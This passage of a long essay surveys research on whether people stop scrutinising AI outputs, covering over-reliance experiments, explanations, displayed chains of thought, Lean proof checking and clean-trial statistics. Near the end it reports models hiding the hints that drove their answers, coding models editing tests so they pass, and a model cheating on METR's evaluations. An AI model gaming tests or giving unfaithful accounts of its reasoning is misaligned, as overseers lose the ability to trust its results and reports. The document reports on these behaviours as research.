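| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payments made people with AI more accurate, and in the second and third experiments these people consulted the chatbot less often. But the payments did little to bring back "I don't know" answers. Under the payment rules, a person should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people playing for money with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If their confidence had matched their accuracy, they would have gained almost 5 cents per question by answering. Instead, they lost about 6 cents per question,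 while people without AI lost about 1 cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose an unreliable chatbot to rule out sensible delegation, but the participants did not know it was unreliable, and nobody told them during the study. When the researchers asked some leading chatbots the same questions, all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. A participant who had found chatbots useful on other subjects was wrong to trust this one, but not obviously foolish. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

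When no money was at stake, people with AI gave more answers than people without it, but only 9.2% of their answers were right, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. Some of them must have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, because the chatbot gave a different one. That looks more like giving up their own judgment than getting help with questions they couldn't answer.

The researchers suggest three possible causes: people trust the AI, having an answer available makes committing to one seem less risky, or fluent prose cuts doubt short. A question about a turtle is not complex, and none of these causes requires people to find the machine too complex to question.

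The confidence ratings also fit misplaced trust better than surrender of P22's kind. In the second experiment, without money, average confidence was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it. P22, who crossed their fingers, would presumably have given a low number. People who supervise coding agents (AI systems that write and change software) can be just as confident. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that in 34 of 43 tasks in which people failed to deal with a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the result met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A confident person may still have stopped asking questions because the system seemed too clever for them, but most of these people do not seem to have been worried.

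A study by Liu and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, comes closer to P22. Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and logged how 77 people used them. Those who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip trying to understand the task and accept misinformation despite hesitating. The hesitation is interesting because a person who hesitates has noticed a reason to check. The logs do not show whether these people went ahead because they felt unable to check or because they wanted to finish.

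### Signs of deference in ordinary use

Laboratory participants have little to lose, so it also helps to study how people use chatbots in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers looked for signs of disempowerment, including conversations with the potential to distort a user's picture of reality. They estimate that this potential was severe in roughly one conversation in 1,300, which would mean about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

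The analysis also tracked "authority projection", in which users treat the chatbot as an authority. This and other "amplifying factors", such as vulnerability, were associated with higher rates of disempowerment. This is consistent with some people giving up their judgment to a machine they look up to, but people already in trouble may also be more inclined to look up to one.

These rates mostly concern what a conversation could do to someone, and they are not estimates of epistemic surrender. The researchers found lower rates when they looked for signs that the effect had actually occurred. A transcript can't show whether the user later checked the answer or ignored it. The measure also misses the most ordinary cases. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk of disempowerment, but that category would include a student who hands in code that nobody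 on the team can check.

In studies of schools, researchers read surrender into results that have other explanations. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained, and calls this pattern "the behavioral signature of that surrender operating at population scale". But the pattern also varied with supervision. Students did less work when nobody was watching long before chatbots existed, and these students may have known that they could do the problems themselves.

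Lawyers who file citations invented by a chatbot are a clearer example of people failing to check its output. A chatbot can produce a convincing case name, court and date for a judgment that does not exist. Blanchard and colleagues cite Damien Charlotin's public database, which had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by 14 May 2026. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court penalised lawyers in 2023 for submitting such material. In 2024, a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all their files after they used cases invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute.

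A lawyer can usually check whether a case exists in minutes, without knowing anything about language models. Haste or complacency therefore explains these filings much better than a failure to understand the technology. Courts have similarly treated the false citations as failures of professional verification, not as excusable faults in a tool. But the database cannot show how common the failure is, because it contains only the filings that someone caught, and nobody has counted the ones that lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly.

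Courts do not always expect users to check a chatbot's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A passenger who believes an airline about its own rules has good reason to defer to it.

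### How to isolate epistemic surrender

None of these experiments varied how incomprehensible the chatbot seemed. To test whether seeming incomprehensible makes people stop questioning a chatbot, a researcher would have to change how complex it looks while keeping its accuracy and the effort needed to check its answers the same.

1. Everyone gets advice on a series of puzzles from a computer program, with the same answers in the same words.
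2. One group reads that the program follows a dozen simple rules, and sees the rules. The other reads that the answers come from a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and that nobody can trace how it reaches them.
3. Both groups watch the program get 16 of 20 practice puzzles right, and then estimate how often it will be right in future.
4. In the main round, people can accept an answer, reject it or say "I don't know". They can also press a button that shows them how to test the answer in ten seconds.
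5. Afterwards they say how able they felt to challenge the program.

As with Haubitz's sales forecasts, the researcher could give both descriptions without lying if a set of rules and a network gave the same answers to the chosen puzzles, including the same wrong ones.

The practice round matters because people may assume that a more complex program is better, as Haubitz's workers perhaps did. If the two groups still expect different accuracy after watching the same 20 puzzles, any difference in checking could come from ordinary trust. If they expect the same accuracy, but the people with the neural network press the button less often and say they felt less able to challenge it, that would be good evidence of epistemic surrender.

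Such an experiment could be small if the effect is large. Suppose each person faces one wrong answer, and half of those with the simple rules check it but only 30% of those with the neural network do. With about 90 people in each group, the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the figures were 50% and 45%, the researcher would need about 1,560 people in each group for the same chance. None of the experiments described here would have been big enough to detect that smaller difference in a single comparison of this kind.

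A third group could read about the neural network and also practise checking the answers to a few puzzles, without learning how the network works. This practice should bring back much of the checking if people stop questioning a system because they assume they can't judge what they don't understand. It should make less difference if they were only saving effort, because they would already have known they could check.

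## Whether explanations restore scrutiny

If people stop questioning technology because they do not understand it, explaining it should lead them to question it again. Lawmakers have partly adopted this approach. EU data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some others.

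An explanation could restore the belief Weber described, that someone can find out the reasons. It could also give people something to check. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application and lists the applicant's income as £3,000 a year. An applicant who earns £30,000 can spot the missing zero without knowing anything else about the program.

If explanations restore scrutiny, people who get them should reject more of a system's wrong answers than people who get the same answers without explanations.

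### A model with nothing hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations restore scrutiny in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked people to estimate what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a statistical model. In the first of four experiments, some of the 1,250 participants saw the model's whole formula, which added a fixed sum for each bathroom and each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about a flat or eight, but the researchers chose flats for which the two versions nearly always gave the same price.

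People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. Yet on ordinary flats they followed it about as closely as people who had the hidden eight-fact version. The researchers invented the last flat to test whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, it priced the flat much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

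People questioned the hidden model about as much as the transparent one on ordinary flats, and more on the strangest flat. If people stopped questioning what they cannot understand, they would have questioned the hidden model less. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that nobody is in awe of a house-price formula, even a hidden one, but the participants who were shown the model understood it and still missed its worst mistake.

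Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to read, so they missed how unusual the flat was. Two later experiments fit this idea. When people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual flats, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

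### Explanations that persuade

Most systems are too complicated to show in full, so designers usually explain one answer at a time. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. Two involved deciding whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the third used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

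On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%, a difference that chance could easily produce. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations just made people more willing to agree.

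The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, an explanation improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on this task without help, and may have learned to rely on the AI less.

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was much better than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time. So anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked helpful.

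An explanation may not need content to be persuasive. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people advice from a prototype nutrition app. Some got a real explanation, some got one that told them nothing, and some got no explanation. People trusted the app about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The study was small, and it measured how much people said they trusted the app, not whether they caught its errors.

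People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has worked. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called people's tendency to overrate how well they understand a mechanism the "illusion of explanatory depth". According to the summary of their research in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence drops sharply. Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who had seen an AI system's explanations felt they understood it but did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding.

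Explanations may not restore scrutiny, because they can make people feel able to challenge a system without making them any better at judging its output. A student who reads a tidy justification and thinks she understands has not surrendered, but she may check the output no more than a student who has stopped questioning it.

Good explanations are also hard to write. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers had to explain a medical AI system to the people who would use it. The researchers judged that anyone without expertise in machine learning would be unable to understand 88% of the resulting explanations, partly because they used terms such as "confusion matrix". A right to an explanation is of little use to people who get explanations like these.

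### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they saved people no effort. If reading the explanation of an answer takes as long as working out the answer, a person has no reason to read it. Explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer take much less effort than doing the task.

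Their theory treats checking as a choice between costs and benefits, and simple arithmetic can illustrate it. Suppose that an AI picks the right exit from a maze with probability p, that a right answer is worth V, that solving the maze oneself costs t, and that checking the AI's explanation costs k. Suppose also that a check always reveals a mistake, and that the person then solves the maze. Checking is better than accepting the answer unread when

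k < (1 − p)(V − t).

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each minute of effort is worth 20p. A hard maze takes five minutes to solve and an easy one takes 30 seconds. The table shows a person's average gain after subtracting the cost of the effort.

| Maze, time to check and prize | Accept unread | Check the explanation | Solve it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 30 seconds, £2 | £1.60 | £1.70 | £1.00 |
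| Hard, 2 minutes, £2 | £1.60 | £1.40 | £1.00 |
| Easy, 30 seconds, £2 | £1.60 | £1.88 | £1.90 |
| Hard, 2 minutes, £5 | £4.00 | £4.40 | £4.00 |

In a hard maze, a quick explanation makes checking worthwhile, but a slow one does so only if the prize is larger. An explanation adds nothing in an easy maze, because the person may as well solve the maze themselves.

In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a right answer paid more.

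A maze suits the theory unusually well because anyone can trace a highlighted path and see whether it hits a wall, whereas a patient cannot check an explanation of her diagnosis that way. The formula also predicts that people will check less as systems improve. If the AI in the first row were right 99% of the time, checking would be worthwhile only if it took less than three seconds.

In these terms, someone who surrenders treats k, the effort of checking, as too high. P22's team may have been right that it was, but a person can also overestimate k, and then an explanation helps only if it shows how easy the check is.

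Designers can also make people think whether or not it seems worthwhile. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which include making people wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to their own answer before seeing it. The participants, who numbered 200 according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, made decisions about nutrition. Those who faced a forcing function accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who got simple explanations.

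The method had drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also accepted fewer of the right suggestions, and they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The people who benefited most had a high "need for cognition", meaning roughly that they enjoy hard thinking, so forcing did least for the people least inclined to check. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that doctors and judges may put up with such obstacles, but people usually abandon consumer products that make them think harder.

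### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations are arguments that the answer is right rather than accounts of how the system produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and clickable source links on 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The last column of the table shows how often participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question.

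| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Would follow up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and they more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask further questions. If people stopped asking questions because they didn't understand, explanations should have made more of them want to ask. Some had presumably just learned what they wanted to know, but people were no less satisfied when the explanation supported a false answer.

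Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. One response from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, against 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A reader can catch such an error with a single division, which fits the theory that people check when checking takes little effort.

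Sources were the only addition that raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were also unusually good, leading to real and mostly accurate pages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise people's trust even when they give the answer little support.

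Showing people more detailed evidence does not necessarily change what they do. In a small experiment, *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in a chatbot's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. With the interface, people trusted the chatbot less but did not rely on it significantly less. The researchers suggest that people had too little time to both learn the interface and edit their work.

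Chatbots can also express uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to match its confidence. This narrowed the gap between how often people thought the model was right and how often it was. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, so it doesn't help with errors the model makes with full confidence. Bansal's participants also had to catch the mistakes the AI was sure about, even when they knew how confident it was.

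### Displayed chains of thought

Many newer chatbots show what looks like their thinking. A "reasoning model" writes intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before it writes the answer. This often makes the answer more accurate, because a language model produces text one small piece at a time and each piece can build on the steps already written.

A model's chain of thought affects its answer, but it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached that answer. The model chooses each piece of text through a large calculation that the text does not describe. Training that rewards right answers does not ensure that the text mentions everything that influenced them. If a doctor asks about a rash and adds that a colleague suspects measles, the model might settle on measles because of that remark, then write an argument based entirely on the rash. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues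 at Anthropic tested this by putting hints in questions, and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Users may not see the full chain of thought. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. A summary can leave out a mistake that readers could have found in the full text.

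An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. If it contains a sum that the user can redo, it doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer that way, just as a formal proof is valid however its author thought of it. But people may treat the text as evidence of careful thinking and not redo the sum.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing a chain of thought encourages people to defer.

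1. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like someone who is thinking.
2. People can then imagine handing their own thinking over to it.
3. They actually do so if they also believe that it knows more or reasons better than they do, and machines have long had a reputation for being objective and precise.
4. Once they defer on one task, they may assume that the system is good at others. For example, they may trust a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans to recognise rarer diseases.

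They add that looking like a thinker is not enough on its own, since most people would not let just any human calculate a dose of medicine. They want companies to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, and AI training courses to warn against relying on such reasons.

Lack and colleagues argue for this but did not test it in an experiment, and they say that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary on Google click through to its source, but someone who only wants a film's release date has little reason to click. Their best example is an earlier study in which some clinicians said "the model must know something I don't" when an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts. The contradiction should have made them doubt the AI, but their response was very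 close to epistemic surrender.

Palod and colleagues tested displayed reasoning directly. They gave eight hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to people who had finished high school but were unlikely to solve them. The AI's answers to half the problems were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
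|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw a full chain of thought accepted many more right answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so the table does not support the abstract's claim that chains of thought made people accept more answers whether or not the answers were right. People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

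Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the full chains of thought only 56.5% of the time. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so the arguments could not have described how the first model reached its answer. Their higher ratings look like another case of the illusion of explanatory depth.

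*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) further supports Lack's argument. The researchers gave participants a relevant piece of information and told them that the AI did not have it. Participants still agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and about 81% of the time when they saw reasoning, whether it was long or short. The increase is small, but participants knew exactly what the AI had missed, so seeing its reasoning should not have made them more willing to agree with it.

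### AI literacy training

It is unclear whether training people before they see a persuasive explanation would protect them. People who know less about AI may be keener to use it, but this doesn't show that teaching them about it would help them notice its errors. The participants who saw the house-price formula knew their model as completely as any course could have taught them, yet they did worse than those who didn't see it when judging the flat with three bathrooms.

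General warnings do not seem to help much. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT to diagnose patients. The standard notice that it can make mistakes did not change how much the students followed its advice. In another study, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods it had produced. People who know that a chatbot is sometimes wrong still have to work out which of its answers are wrong. Lack's proposed warning about chains of thought might have the same weakness.

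Practical training can even backfire. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those also trained to use it. The training covered how to write good prompts, and it may have made the consultants more confident in the results.

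Telling people where a system fails looks more promising. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that, across three tasks, this helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The note about unusual flats worked in much the same way, because it showed people where to look without teaching them anything about the model.

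Knowing the subject helps too. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on skin conditions in which explanations from a language model made laypeople more prone to automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A course on neural networks cannot replace that medical knowledge. It may not even stop people from treating a chatbot as a thinking person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that knowing a chatbot is a computer may not be enough to prevent this.

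Lists of a system's weaknesses also go out of date. A user who has learned where last year's model makes mistakes may check this year's model in the wrong places.

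## How to check an output that nobody can follow

Explaining a system does not reliably make people question it, but they can check some of its answers without an explanation. Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding these factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication, which can be done mentally as 90² − 7² = 8,100 − 49 = 8,051. The check works whether the chatbot calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed.

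The gap between the time it takes to find a number's factors and the time it takes to check them widens as the numbers get longer. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors. Similarly, a computer may need all night to produce a school timetable, but anyone can look through it for a teacher booked in two rooms at once.

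How easy an answer is to check depends on what it claims. If a chatbot says that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, there are no factors to multiply together as a check. The obvious way to check is to divide 8,053 by all 24 primes up to 89. The claim is true, but checking it this way means doing all the work again. Likewise, a lawyer can quickly look up a case that a chatbot cites, but would need much longer to confirm that no court has ever ruled on the point.

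A check also covers only what someone thought to check. A school timetable that passes a check for clashes may still give one class six hours of maths on a Monday.

### Proofs too long to read

In principle, a reader can check a mathematical proof one step at a time, but some proofs have too many steps. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer.

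Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them must have the fewest countries. They showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. They then used a computer to show that the map could not contain any arrangement on the list, because for each one they could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat them by hand.

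Many mathematicians disliked having to trust the program, but the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand was hard to trust too. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check the proof, gave up, and produced a simpler one with 633 arrangements, which also needed a computer. As far as they knew, nobody had verified all of the original's handwritten part. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the simpler proof in which a computer had checked every step, including the ones people had done by hand.

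In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in a grocer's pyramid of oranges, where they fill about 74% of the space. The proof consisted of some 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent about four years checking it. They reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

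Hales was not satisfied with 99%. He had already started writing a revised proof in enough detail for a computer to check all of it, and he and his collaborators finished in 2014. The result was no easier for a person to follow, but readers no longer had to trust Hales's programs or the referees' thoroughness.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The work has three stages.

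1. A person or an AI system writes the claim as a formal statement.
2. They write a proof of it in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved.

A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers therefore don't have to trust the proof's author, whether that is a professor or a neural network. They still have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to study, and programmers have written independent versions of it.

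People still have to look for gaps, because Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" or add an axiom. Both are easy to search for. Checking that the formal statement matches the claim is much harder. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such numbers. A reader would soon notice this one, but a research-level statement may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a slip in any of them could make the theorem weaker than it looks, or empty.

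On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the five physicists who reviewed the result said "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They checked instead that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. Accepting the proof was not epistemic surrender, because they had worked out which part needed human judgment and judged that part themselves.

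A written proof can be wrong even if a Lean proof of the same theorem is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, but the user's proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the user's argument was sound.

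Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released the proof in September with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest result in the Lean code requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can rely on the code to know that the theorem is true, but they still have to check any estimate they borrow from the paper.

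### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

Some manuscripts deserve more trust than others, because only some of the results have a Lean proof. When OpenAI released ten results in August, it formalised the proofs in Lean and wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that "we take responsibility for their correctness". In October it published Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised more, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*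 (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

For those results, the main remaining question is whether the formal statements are the right ones. The best known may be the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that no efficient method can find even slightly better approximate answers to a whole range of optimisation problems. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof", since it came with a Lean certificate, but that almost none of the 372 breakthroughs seemed to have a human who understood them yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and compared it to something written on psychedelics.

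Readers of the other manuscripts have only the text to judge by. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit and also revised 14 other papers.

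Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding them will be slow if the papers are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Rejecting a solution this way protects a busy editor from being fooled, but it doesn't show whether the solution is correct.

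Mathematicians have confirmed some claims without going through OpenAI's proofs. One example is the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, on which OpenAI's collection contains a result. The conjecture states, roughly, that no yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits gives more information about a noisy copy of the string than the value of a single bit does. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) lists several independent proofs, most of which had help from AI. The team behind one of them reported a complete Lean verification on 24 September, before OpenAI's release. These proofs are good evidence that the conjecture is true, but they do not show that OpenAI's argument works.

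Other mathematicians are trying to make mathematics from the AI era readable. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) explains, in easy steps, Karingula and Lovett's proof of a long-standing conjecture that was solved during the recent surge of AI work. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of OpenAI's 372 groups of results for ideas that others could reuse. It corrects some statements but does not certify the proofs.

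AI systems can also review proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI reviewer, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held. OSVerify's developers have an interest in showing that it works, but another of their examples is a warning that repeated AI checks can miss errors. OSVerify found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after the draft had passed twelve rounds of checks by three leading AI systems.

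Twelve independent rounds, each with an even chance of catching the error, would all have missed it about once in 4,096 tries. So either each round had little chance of catching it, or the systems tended to miss the same errors. In both cases, the twelfth clean report was much less reassuring than its author might have hoped.

### Counting clean trials

*K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that most mathematics written by AI models comes with no formal proof or similar check, and medical or legal answers are even less likely to have one. A user who cannot check an answer can still ask how often the system has been right before. Computational reliabilists rely on this kind of evidence, and the amount they need can be calculated.

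Suppose a system fails with probability f each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is large, a long clean run would be a surprise. Statisticians often ask how large f could be before the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

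| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So 300 clean trials support a failure rate below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

People tend to be satisfied with far fewer trials. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began, and ten clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. Rare disasters require far more trials. If each of the roughly 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003 had given a Patriot battery one chance to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, the army would have needed about 123,000 clean trials to support an error rate below one in 41,000.

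The bound also depends on the trials being independent and on future cases resembling the tests. Asking 300 questions about the same ten tenancy agreements may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. An update to the system or a new kind of user makes the old record less relevant.

Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. When Horizon reported a false shortfall, the Post Office recorded it as a subpostmaster's debt, so the failure did not count against the software. The Post Office could have cited millions of Horizon accounts that nobody had shown to be wrong, but a record compiled this way would have looked excellent however bad Horizon was.

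### When the system cheats

A system may also get a good record by passing tests in ways the test designers did not intend. A coding model asked to make a program pass certain tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result changed greatly depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

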